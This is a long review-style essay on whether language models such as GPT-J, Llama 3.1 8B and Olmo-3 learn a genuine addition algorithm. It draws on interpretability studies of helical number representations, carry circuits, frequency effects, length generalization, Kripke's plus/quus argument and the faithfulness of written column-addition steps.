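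2πa/T + 2πb/T = 2π(a + b)/T

For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 starts at 6 and turns nine steps to reach 5. The circle with period 100 starts at 36 and turns 59 steps to reach 95. The researchers call this the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on small transformers. It has no carrying step. When a sum passes 10, the rotation on the smaller circle continues past 0, while the larger circle and the line represent the sum's size. The same rotation therefore works for sums with and without carries.

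The researchers tested the representation by fitting a helix to GPT-J's operand representations and patching the fitted version into runs with a different operand. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original representation. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix for the sum also described GPT-J's state at the last position well. The model's MLPs in layers 14 to 18 seem to build this helix, and those in layers 19 to 27 seem to turn it into an answer.

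This is good evidence that the model uses helical representations of the operands and the sum. It is weaker evidence for rotation, because a table of stored sums could also produce answers in helical form. The researchers treat the helix for the sum as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm, but they traced individual components mainly in GPT-J.

### One addition module for numbers and months

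Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B reuses one mechanism to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked for the month six months after August, the model seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February. If a model can reuse one mechanism for questions that look nothing like sums, it seems less likely to need separate mechanisms for 24 + 18 and 23 + 18.

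To find where this happens, the researchers searched for small sets of directions in the model's representation that hold one quantity, such as the starting month. They tested each set by swapping its contents between prompts and checking whether the answer changed as predicted. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months with over 95% success. Just after it, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, as expected if the MLP had combined the two quantities.

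They then copied the relevant state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer February. When they copied the state from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model completed it with 14, or sometimes 114. States from questions whose numbers added up to 3 and to 15 produced different numbers, although the answer to both questions is March. So at this stage the model had computed the sum but had not yet converted it to a month.

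The researchers found 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer, that contribute most directly to the sum. Each belongs to a group that works on one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Removing all 28 lowered accuracy on ordinary sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Keeping those 28 and removing the rest of the MLP's neurons lowered it only to 86%, and most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers. The researchers suspect that they missed some neurons with longer periods.

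The first result also limits what kind of switch this model could have. In the range Feucht and colleagues tested, 45% of sums have a carry in the units column. If the model used the 28 neurons only for those sums, removing them could lower accuracy by at most 45 points, and if it used them only for the other sums, by at most 55. Accuracy fell by 71 points, so it must have fallen on both kinds of sum. The same reasoning applies to the more frequent and less frequent halves of the sums. It holds only if they sampled the range evenly, and it can't rule out a switch that affects only a small group, such as sums with the very rarest numbers.

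#### How strong the evidence is

The researchers tested whether the model uses the circles by moving it to a different position on them and checking whether it named the corresponding month. It did, but only after they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. They suggest that the circles alone may not fully override what later layers do. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the company behind the study, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. This steering experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the ablations, which did not enlarge anything.

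The researchers also warn that the mechanism may be specific to Llama 3.1 8B. In that model, it seems to persist through further training. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the months task sharpened the existing circles in layer 18.

Naganna and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the wording of a problem. Removing the neurons shared by their three formats spoiled the answers in each format, while removing random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, keeping only about 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per layer in the later MLPs preserved nearly all performance.

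The shared neurons did not always seem to have exactly the same function. For addition, only 53.9% of them received the same set of heuristic labels in all three formats, although the labels for any two formats overlapped considerably. Some of this disagreement may come from the labelling procedure, which assigns several labels to a neuron. The study varied the format but not the operands, so it provides evidence against a switch that depends on wording, but it doesn't test whether frequency or carries cause a switch.

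### Explanations that hold for only some sums

An explanation of a model's internal steps often fits most inputs but not all. This could mean the model uses another mechanism on the rest. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) developed a way to combine several explanations, each applied only to the inputs it fits (*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*).

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible problems. They tested several explanations of how the model finds the sum. It might add the first two numbers and then the third, add a different pair first, or still hold all three numbers separately at the layer being tested. For each explanation, they swapped the supposed intermediate quantity between pairs of problems and recorded whether the answer changed as predicted.

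At layer 7, no single explanation fitted every problem. The researchers therefore assigned each explanation a set of problems on which its predictions met a required accuracy. They assigned the remaining problems to a trivial explanation, which includes no claims about intermediate steps. An explanation that covers more problems is stronger but more likely to be wrong about some of them. When the required accuracy was high, combinations of explanations covered more problems than any of the explanations they combined. In a similar experiment with logical expressions, one combination covered 88% of the inputs with no failed predictions, while each of its parts covered less than half.

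This method could be useful for finding a switch, because the researcher does not have to guess the deciding property in advance. One could assign sums to explanations and then check whether the groups differ in operand frequency, carries or length. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a made-up model that changes the order of addition depending on the size of the first number. They did not find this behavior in GPT-2.

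Their results don't establish a switch either. At a given layer, the model may be further along on some problems than on others, and the researchers describe their explanations as different points in one process. The same possibility applies to a finding by Baeumel and colleagues in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the correct answer appeared among the likely outputs from layer 26 for sums up to 99, but only around layers 35 to 40 for larger ones. They say this could indicate different mechanisms, but a single mechanism that reaches the answer sooner for small sums would give the same result. Small sums also tend to have more frequent operands and fewer carries.

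### What circuit studies can miss

Circuit studies usually average over many prompts, which can hide a mechanism the model uses on only a few of them. If one component raises the probability of the right answer by 0.9 on a tenth of the problems and does nothing on the rest, its average effect is 0.09. Another component that adds 0.2 on every problem will look more than twice as important, although the first is crucial where it is active. Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged their patching results over 100 pairs of prompts, so a mechanism used for one sum in ten would have affected only about ten pairs.

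Sun and colleagues averaged within each combination of lengths, but most of these groups included sums both with and without carries, so their analysis could miss a carry mechanism that worked the same way at every length.

Many studies also keep only the problems that the model answers correctly. Nikankin and colleagues did this when measuring how well their circuit explained the model, Kantamneni and Tegmark in their patching experiments, and Naganna and colleagues when selecting neurons. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which used an earlier method related to that of Pîslar and colleagues, also looked for the largest set of inputs that one explanation fits, but only among correctly answered examples. This choice is reasonable because a failed run may contain no working mechanism to find. But if a model handles some problems by a less reliable method, the filter removes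 a larger share of those problems than of the others.

This matters most for GPT-J, where Razeghi and colleagues found the largest frequency effects. If the problems in their preprint's multiplication test are ranked by how often operand and answer appear together, a sample of GPT-J's correct answers would contain about nine times as many problems from the most frequent tenth as from the least frequent tenth. The bias would be smaller for addition, where GPT-J is more accurate, but would still favour frequent numbers. So we can't tell from the helix found in GPT-J whether the model treats frequent and rare numbers alike.

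Llama 3.1 8B gave the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October". When Feucht and colleagues transferred its internal state on such questions into an ordinary addition prompt, the model produced the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. Someone who looked only at the wrong answers might have concluded that the model used a different method for these questions.

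### Separating frequency from carries

Frequent numbers tend to produce fewer carries, partly because many of them are round. If a number ends in the digit d and the other operand's last digit is random, then

chance of a carry from the units = d / 10

A number ending in 0 never produces a carry out of the units, and one ending in 9 does 90% of the time. Small numbers, which are also common, rarely carry out of the tens because their leading digits are small.

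This is enough to create an apparent frequency effect. For example, a model whose accuracy does not depend on frequency might get 95% of sums right without a units carry and 75% with one. It would score 95% on sums with a number ending in 0 and 77% on sums with a number ending in 9. If the numbers ending in 0 were frequent and those ending in 9 were rare, the 18-point difference would be slightly larger than GPT-J's gap of 16.8 points between frequent and rare first operands in addition. Conversely, a model that handles rare numbers badly may seem to have trouble with carries.

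A crossed design would separate the two by combining each level of frequency with each kind of sum. Using 24 and the less frequent 23, for example, one could compare 24 + 18, 24 + 13, 23 + 18 and 23 + 13. Adding 18 produces a carry with either number, and adding 13 produces none. The second operands must be about equally frequent in the model's training text, or the comparison between carry and no carry would again include a difference in frequency. The first quantity to compute is

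interaction = [score(24 + 18) − score(24 + 13)] − [score(23 + 18) − score(23 + 13)]

Each bracket gives the effect of a carry for one operand. The score could be accuracy or, for models that make almost no errors, a measure of the probability of the correct answer. If the model recalls sums with 24 but computes sums with 23, a carry should lower the score only for sums with 23, and the interaction will be positive. If frequency and carries affect one mechanism independently, the interaction should be close to zero.

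A positive interaction would still not prove that the model switches mechanisms, since an imprecise representation of 23 might make it harder for the model to tell whether the units reach 10. Repeating the test after removing the attention heads that bring in a carry, as Wang and colleagues did, would be more informative. The table shows the answers one would expect.

| Problem | Correct answer | Carry removed, no switch | Carry removed, sums with 24 recalled |
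|---|---|---|---|
| 24 + 18 | 42 | 32 | 42 |
| 24 + 13 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| 23 + 18 | 41 | 31 | 31 |
| 23 + 13 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Only 24 + 18 distinguishes the two possibilities. A complete test would also have to damage the supposed store of sums, which should impair the model's answers to both problems with 24 but not to either problem with 23. The weight edit that Merullo and colleagues used to impair recitation might be a starting point, although it also impairs some arithmetic.

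The experiment would need many such sets of four problems, matched for operand size and answer frequency, because the answers 42 and 41 may differ in frequency, as may the exact sums. It would also need a model with both public training text and known carry heads. Wang and colleagues found such heads in models without public training text, so the first step would be to look for similar heads in an OLMo or Pythia model that adds well enough.

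## What it takes to say that a model has learned an addition algorithm

When someone says that a model has learned an addition algorithm, they may be making any of these claims:

- the model gives correct sums over some range of numbers
- it uses one procedure throughout that range
- the procedure would give correct sums for numbers of any length

A model's measured accuracy on addition depends on the range of numbers tested and how they are sampled. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* reports that GPT-4 got at least 99 of 100 random additions right at every length up to five digits, while its accuracy on multiplication fell from 99% at one digit to 5% at five. Random additions rarely contain long carry chains, so the high addition score is compatible with the failure on 633331 + 266667 that Wang and colleagues describe.

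The claims can come apart, as these cases show.

| Mechanism | Correct up to five digits | One procedure | Correct at any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored answer for every pair of numbers up to five digits | Yes | No | No |
| Column addition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Column addition that sees carries from only two columns away | On 98.65% of random sums | Yes | No |
| Column addition with occasional random slips | Mostly | Yes | The procedure is, but its execution is not |

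The third row gives the rule that Quirke and Barez found in their one-layer transformer. It fails whenever a carry has to pass through two columns that each sum to 9. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this rule from column addition with random slips. The rule would get about 64% of random 100-digit sums right. So would a system that does full column addition but slips in 0.45% of columns, since 0.9955¹⁰⁰ is about 0.64. Telling them apart requires checking which sums go wrong and whether the same sums go wrong again when repeated.

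### Familiar numbers and imprecise inputs

One argument against an algorithm starts from frequency:

1. An addition algorithm works equally well on familiar and unfamiliar numbers.
2. Language models add familiar numbers more accurately.
3. So language models do not use an addition algorithm.

The evidence for the second premise comes mainly from GPT-J. Razeghi and colleagues found that it is more accurate at arithmetic with numbers that appear often in its training text. Nobody has shown the same for short sums in newer models, which make too few errors for a difference in accuracy to appear.

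The first premise holds for an algorithm on paper but may not hold for a system that carries it out. A model that adds perfectly but sometimes misreads 23 as 28 will sometimes answer 46 to 23 + 18. If it misreads rare numbers more often than common ones, its accuracy will depend on frequency even though it uses the same procedure for every number.

People who know how to add also respond more slowly and make more errors as the numbers get larger, which psychologists call the problem-size effect. For single-digit multiplication, *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries* describes an explanation that closely resembles the frequency hypothesis for models. Children practise large problems such as 9 × 8 less than small ones such as 2 × 3, so the answers are harder to retrieve from memory. Large problems also tend to have competing answers. For example, 8 × 6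 may bring to mind 56 as well as 48.

Psychologists also dispute the roles of lookup and computation in human arithmetic. *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* explains that a person might solve 5 + 7 by retrieving 12 directly, by breaking the problem into 5 + 5 = 10 and 10 + 2 = 12, or by counting up from 5. Retrieval takes a single step, while the other two methods require keeping track of intermediate results.

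Early evidence suggested that children add by counting, while adults retrieve the answer from memory. *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* recounts a study by Groen and Parkman in which the time first graders took to add two digits rose by about 410 milliseconds for each unit of the smaller number. For adults, the increase was about 20 milliseconds per unit, which seemed too short for counting.

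Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, defend the view that adults may still count when they add small numbers, but quickly and unconsciously. When adults add 1 to a number from 2 to 4, their solution times rise by 28 milliseconds per unit, compared with 7 for somewhat larger numbers. Thevenot and Barrouillet argue that this difference would be expected if people can mentally scan a short stretch of the number line but not a longer one. They are responding to Chen and Campbell, who maintain that retrieval explains the results. If response times haven't settled how adults add small numbers, a difference in a model's accuracy between common and rare numbers is unlikely to settle how the model adds.

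People can know an addition algorithm and still do better on familiar problems. Much of that difference may come from retrieval, so the human comparison doesn't show that the algorithm itself causes it. An adult who hesitates over 8 × 6 can fall back on counting or pencil and paper, whereas GPT-J's low accuracy on products with rare numbers suggests that it had no reliable fallback.

The argument would be stronger if its second premise were that accuracy depends on how familiar the whole sum is, even when the operands are equally familiar. Stored answers would explain that pattern, but imprecise inputs would not. Even then, the model might store only some answers and compute the rest, as adults probably do.

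### When a separate part for carries matters

Another argument is that if different components handle different sums, the model has a collection of methods rather than an algorithm. This argument is based on the attention heads and neurons that matter mainly for sums with carries.

This assumes that a single procedure must use the same parts on every input. Column addition does not use the same parts every time, because it adds 1 only in some columns. Kruthoff's small transformers had neurons for adding the carry, but they still needed the ordinary digit sums on problems with carries.

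Requiring a procedure's branches to cover every case is more reasonable, but too weak by itself. A table of all sums of two numbers below 1,000 covers every case in its range with a million separate branches that have nothing in common. Column addition differs because its branches share intermediate quantities and the number of branches stays fixed as the operands get longer. With 100 ordered pairs of digits and two possible incoming carries, 200 cases are enough for any column of any sum.

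By this standard, there is a good case that the accurate two-layer transformers Quirke and colleagues studied learned an addition procedure, at least for the lengths they were trained on. The case is weaker for the models Wang and colleagues studied. Removing those models' carry heads left the rest of the sum intact, so they seem to add the carry to a calculation they use whether or not there is one. But they often get a carry wrong when it starts several columns away, so their procedure is incomplete, though they may well use the same one for near and distant carries.

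In people, a carry may act more like a switch between retrieval and calculation. In *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network*, adults reported how they had solved multiplications with larger numbers. In one set of problems, they said they had retrieved 44.8% of the answers from memory when there was no carry and 13.2% when there was one. In another set, they reported 24.1% and 5.8%. The adults presumably knew how to multiply in columns throughout, so a person can have an algorithm and use it only when memory fails.

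But these reports may be inaccurate. In *Give or Take*, adults said they had retrieved 62.8% of their answers to addition problems and counted for 23.7%. If Thevenot and Barrouillet are right that some counting is unconscious, people will mistake it for retrieval. Claude 3.5 Haiku erred in the opposite direction by describing a procedure, carrying the 1, that did not match its internal steps.

### New symbols, swapped operands and longer numbers

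A third argument is that someone who understands addition can add in a different notation, in either order and with longer numbers, so a model that can't do these things must be relying on familiar patterns. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested all three abilities on 100,000 additions with operands up to 2⁶⁴, a twenty-digit number, and let the models write out their steps. (This is a different Yan from the one who probed Llama 3 for carries.)

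#### Replacing the digits

The twelve leading models in the main comparison got between 73.8% and 99.8% of the ordinary sums right. When the researchers replaced the ten digits with letters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 7.5%. GPT-4o scored 9.6% with letters, DeepSeek-V3 scored 16.1%, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons at length before answering scored 56.0%. These last three scores are higher than the maximum of 7.5% given in the abstract.

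The prompt listed the sum of every pair of letters, such as "v + v = du", which stands for 5 + 5 = 10, so the models did not have to work out what the letters meant. The prompt also included instructions for aligning the numbers, adding each column and carrying, along with two worked examples.

Even so, the test requires more than the rule for carrying. A model that adds digits column by column can use stored digit sums. With letters, it has to take every digit sum from the prompt, which is closer to learning a code. The tokenizer may also merge several letters into one token, so the model doesn't receive each column separately. A model could therefore have a good procedure for adding decimal numbers and still fail this test. None of the three claims requires the procedure to work in every notation.

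A variant of the test supports this objection. Yan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a cipher that used the ordinary digits with changed meanings. On sums of up to three digits, the model's accuracy was 1.3%, compared with 55.4% when the cipher used letters. If the only problem were that the model lacked a rule for column addition, digits should be no harder than letters. It seems more likely that what the model had stored about the ordinary digits interfered.

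Models that reason at length also tended to do better. Llama 3.3 70B solved 4.0% of the letter problems, while a Llama 70B model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 solved 27.2%. This suggests that some failures came from mistakes in carrying out the instructions, although the two models differ in more than how much they write.

The results of further training are harder to reconcile with a general column procedure. After training on letter sums, Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.9% of those with up to three letters per number, 69.4% with four to six and 1.2% with ten to twelve. Before this training, it solved 79% of ordinary sums with ten to twelve digits. If it had a procedure for long sums that worked with any table of digit sums, learning the new table should have been enough for long letter sums too. The training seems to have taught it short letter sums instead. Its accuracy on ordinary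 digits also fell to zero, though perhaps only because it had learned to answer everything in letters.

#### Swapping the operands

Yan and colleagues also counted how often a model solved A + B but failed on B + A. At its least random output setting, Qwen2.5-7B did this on 7,442 of 50,000 pairs (15%). They treat such failures as evidence that models have not learned the rules of addition.

But a model that makes unrelated errors on the two orders will also do this. If it solves a fraction *p* of the problems in either order, the chance that it gets A + B right and B + A wrong is

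*p*(1 − *p*)

For Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 83% of the sums, this is about 14%. The observed rate is therefore close to what random slips would produce even in a model that always used the same procedure.

Failures that persist across repeated attempts are better evidence that the order of the operands affects the model's answer. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and counted the pairs where the difference held in all ten. They found 151 such pairs (0.3%) for Qwen2.5-7B and 1,771 (3.5%) for Llama 3.3 70B. Random errors are unlikely to explain these pairs, but such pairs are a small share of the total.

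#### Accuracy that rises with length

Yan and colleagues argue that a model that follows a consistent procedure should never become more accurate as numbers get longer. They report that many models' accuracy fell at four to six digits and then rose at eight to ten.

This is reasonable if length changes only the number of steps. But length can also change how the tokenizer splits the numbers. For example, Bie and colleagues linked GPT-5's tokenizer to its better accuracy at lengths divisible by three. A single procedure that aligns complete three-digit groups more reliably than incomplete ones would produce the same rises and falls in accuracy.

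The effect is also less clear in the one model for which Yan and colleagues list accuracy by length. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, whose tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, fell from 99.5% at one digit to 79.2% at nine, then stayed at about 79% up to thirteen digits before falling further. The plateau needs some explanation, but it is weak evidence that the model uses separate methods at different lengths.

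#### Numbers longer than any in training

To test whether a model can add numbers of any length, we need to know the longest numbers it was trained on. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, controlled this by fine-tuning pretrained models on 50,000 additions of numbers up to a chosen length, then testing them on slightly longer numbers.

They also tried helping the model in two ways. One added explicit features of each number's value and trained the model to represent quantities such as digit positions and carries. The other, called Abacus, gave the model each digit's column.

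| Model | Longest in training | Within that length (%) | 1–2 digits longer (%) | 3–4 digits longer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| with number features | 15 digits | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| with number features | 20 digits | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| with Abacus | 20 digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie 7B | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
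| with number features | 30 digits | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

Random errors in each column can't explain such a collapse in accuracy. If the error rate per column were constant, a model that gets 94.4% of sums right at up to 15 digits should still get most 17-digit sums right. The plain models had learned something that depended on the length of the numbers, which is strong evidence that their method would not work for numbers of arbitrary length.

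It is less clear which part of the method failed. Abacus gives the model no information about how to add or carry, yet it raised Qwen3's accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer from zero to 34.2%. So part of the problem was finding the right columns. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both whether the model can represent them and whether it can apply the procedure to them.

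A better test would change one of these at a time. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) describes such a design for small models trained on two-digit addition. The first step puts the same small numbers in a three-digit layout, so only the format is new. The next steps use real three-digit sums, first without a carry into the hundreds (241 + 320), then with one (289 + 173), and finally with a carry into a new thousands digit (782 + 289). If a model fails as soon as the layout changes, that failure doesn't show that it can't carry.

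Barman and colleagues also asked whether better internal information about the sum would help. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.2 1B to recover the last digit of the sum, (a + b) mod 10, just before the answer. The probes were right 12.7% of the time in the plain model and 84.8% in the model with number features. But the model with features still solved only 0.1% of sums three or four digits longer than those in training. Making the last digit easier to recover was therefore not enough for the model to add longer numbers.

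The linear probe's failure to read the last digit does not mean that the plain model couldn't compute it, since the model got 94.4% of its sums right within the trained range. The probes also covered only numbers below 1,000, so the results don't show whether the information is still there at 18 or 19 digits.

### Plus and quus

Barman and colleagues argue that even if a model passed every test at every length anyone tried, this would not establish that it had learned addition. They rely on an argument that the philosopher Saul Kripke developed in 1982 from Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule.

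Imagine a person who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic now suggests that by "plus" they had always meant another function, which Kripke called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

All of the person's earlier answers fit quus as well as plus. If the person had meant quus, the right answer to "68 + 57" would be 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about the person's past makes it true that they meant plus rather than quus. Similarly, a model's training sums of up to 15 digits fit both addition and a function that matches addition up to 15 digits but returns something else beyond that.

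One reply is that the person was disposed to answer 125 all along. Barman and colleagues answer that this leaves the question open, because one must then explain why it was a disposition to add rather than to "quadd". A disposition formed on small numbers is not guaranteed to hold for large ones.

Kripke's solution was that an answer is correct if it survives correction by a community of speakers. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) similarly argues that the norms of language come from its social function, and that rules model consistencies in behaviour rather than produce them. Barman and colleagues think this appeal to a community helps less with language models, because a model under test faces only a fixed set of questions, while a speaker continues to be corrected by other people. Even if a community determines that 125 is the correct answer, we still don't know what ability produced it.

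This argument is difficult to use for evaluating models because no finite test could satisfy the sceptic. It applies equally to a model that has added a billion thousand-digit numbers without an error, a model that has added only ten, and every person who has ever added, so we can't use it to determine which of them have learned addition.

Barman and colleagues overstate the plus/quus problem when they write that it predicts a collapse on longer numbers. The sceptic's point is about what justifies a conclusion, and it holds whether or not a model collapses. The collapse of the plain models in their experiment is good evidence that those models had not learned an addition algorithm, but it is an empirical result that could have come out the other way.

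Ordinary evidence about which function a model computes can also include its mechanism. Quirke and Barez's one-layer transformer computes something very like quus, in that it agrees with addition on most sums but departs from it on long carry chains. The researchers could predict which sums it would get wrong because they knew which columns it used for each carry. If no part of a mechanism depended on the length of the numbers, that would be a reason to expect it to work on longer ones. This would not answer Kripke's sceptic, but people accept similar reasons for trusting a pocket calculator with a new sum.

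### Sums that a model writes out

We say that a person knows how to add even if they can't add two 30-digit numbers in their head, because they could do it on paper, where each column needs only two digits and a carry. Written steps might help a model in the same way, since it could write down each carry and read it back for the next column.

Barman and colleagues tested this by giving models a rule for adding one column at a time. After every step, the model had to write the remaining digits of both numbers, the carry and the answer so far. They used 100 pairs of numbers at each length. Qwen3-32B got 90 of the sums right at five digits and 39 at 35 digits. Llama 3.1 70B got 82 right at five digits and none at 35.

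Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums at five digits, only 24 came with a fully correct sequence of steps. In some of the other 66, it may have made an error in the written steps that didn't affect the result. But it must often have reached the answer without properly following the rule, perhaps by adding the numbers directly. A correct sum after written column addition therefore doesn't prove that the model used the columns to get it.

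#### Whether the written carry matters

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tests whether a model uses the carries it writes. It compares three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct: one trained to imitate example answers, one trained further on preferences between answers, and the final model, which also received reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

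The problems were sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. Dalton searched the public data from these later stages of training for 98 different sums of each length and found 76 of the two-digit sums, one of the four-digit sums (9999 + 1 = 10000) and none of the six-digit sums. The models therefore could not have learned most of the longer answers from this data, though the search did not cover the much larger pretraining text.

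Asking for written steps raised the final model's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1%. The first version's accuracy rose from 79.1% to 84.1%, but this change was not statistically significant. Both comparisons leave out problems on which the model failed to finish an answer. This matters most for the final model, which finished under both kinds of prompt on only 63 of the 128 six-digit problems.

To test whether a carry mattered, Dalton blocked the model's attention to a sentence that used it, such as a line adding 2 + 4 and a carried 1. In the final model, this changed the relevant digit hardly more often than blocking a random sentence did. But the previous sentence usually stated the same carry, so the model could have recovered it from there. When Dalton blocked both sentences, the final model's digit changed significantly more often than when he blocked a random pair.

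This is evidence that the final model uses what it has written about carries. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the carry as column addition does, because blocking the two sentences also disrupted other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing. The test covered 51 four-digit problems.

In another experiment, Dalton gave the models complete reasoning that led to a wrong answer, using ten problems that both the first version and the final model could solve without written steps. Given this reasoning, the first version gave the wrong answer on all ten problems and the final model on seven. Written steps can therefore override an answer the model could have produced directly. But the end of the reasoning often contains the answer, so the models may have copied it instead of continuing from the carries.

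Both the first version and the final model could do short sums without written steps. On 100 problems with two- and four-digit numbers, the first version scored 99% when it answered immediately and 89% when it answered after generating complete reasoning. The final model scored 98% and 95%.

Dalton also tried to change the carry inside the model rather than in the text. Just before the model started its reply, probes could detect an incoming carry with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common case. But pushing the model's state along the probe's direction did not make the model act as though the carry had changed. In another test, Dalton trained an intervention to swap the carry between two problems. On 64 held-out pairs, it produced the intended answer in 1.6% of cases in the first version and 12.5% in the final model. Dalton suggests that the model may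 spread the carry over several positions and layers, or that the interventions targeted the wrong place.

#### Length and carry chains

If the models followed column addition reliably, longer sums would give them more chances to make a mistake, but a carry chain would be no harder than any other series of columns. Length did have a large effect. The final model got nearly all two-digit sums right but only 72.8% of six-digit sums, counting answers with and without written steps but excluding unfinished ones.

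Carry chains had the opposite effect from the one Wang and colleagues found in direct answers. Across the three versions, accuracy was highest (96.8% to 100%) on sums where a carry passed through every column, and lowest (65.6% to 73.8%) on sums with digits that suggest carries but produce no long chain.

This does not show that the models can handle carry chains in general. Dalton drew 128 problems at each length, but the six-digit problems included only 98 different sums. Random six-digit sums almost never repeat, so the 30 repeats must come from the sets built to have particular carries. If the long-chain set consisted mostly of one sum, such as 999999 + 1, a high score would mainly show that the model can answer that sum. A fair test would need many different chains, including ones that start in the middle of a number.

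Dalton also asked the models to write the answer's digits from right to left, as people do in column addition. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 56.9% in the final model and from 81.6% to 22.7% in the first version. The two formats used different sums, and models rarely see answers written backwards. But a model that had worked through the columns on the page would already have the digits in this order and would only need to copy them.
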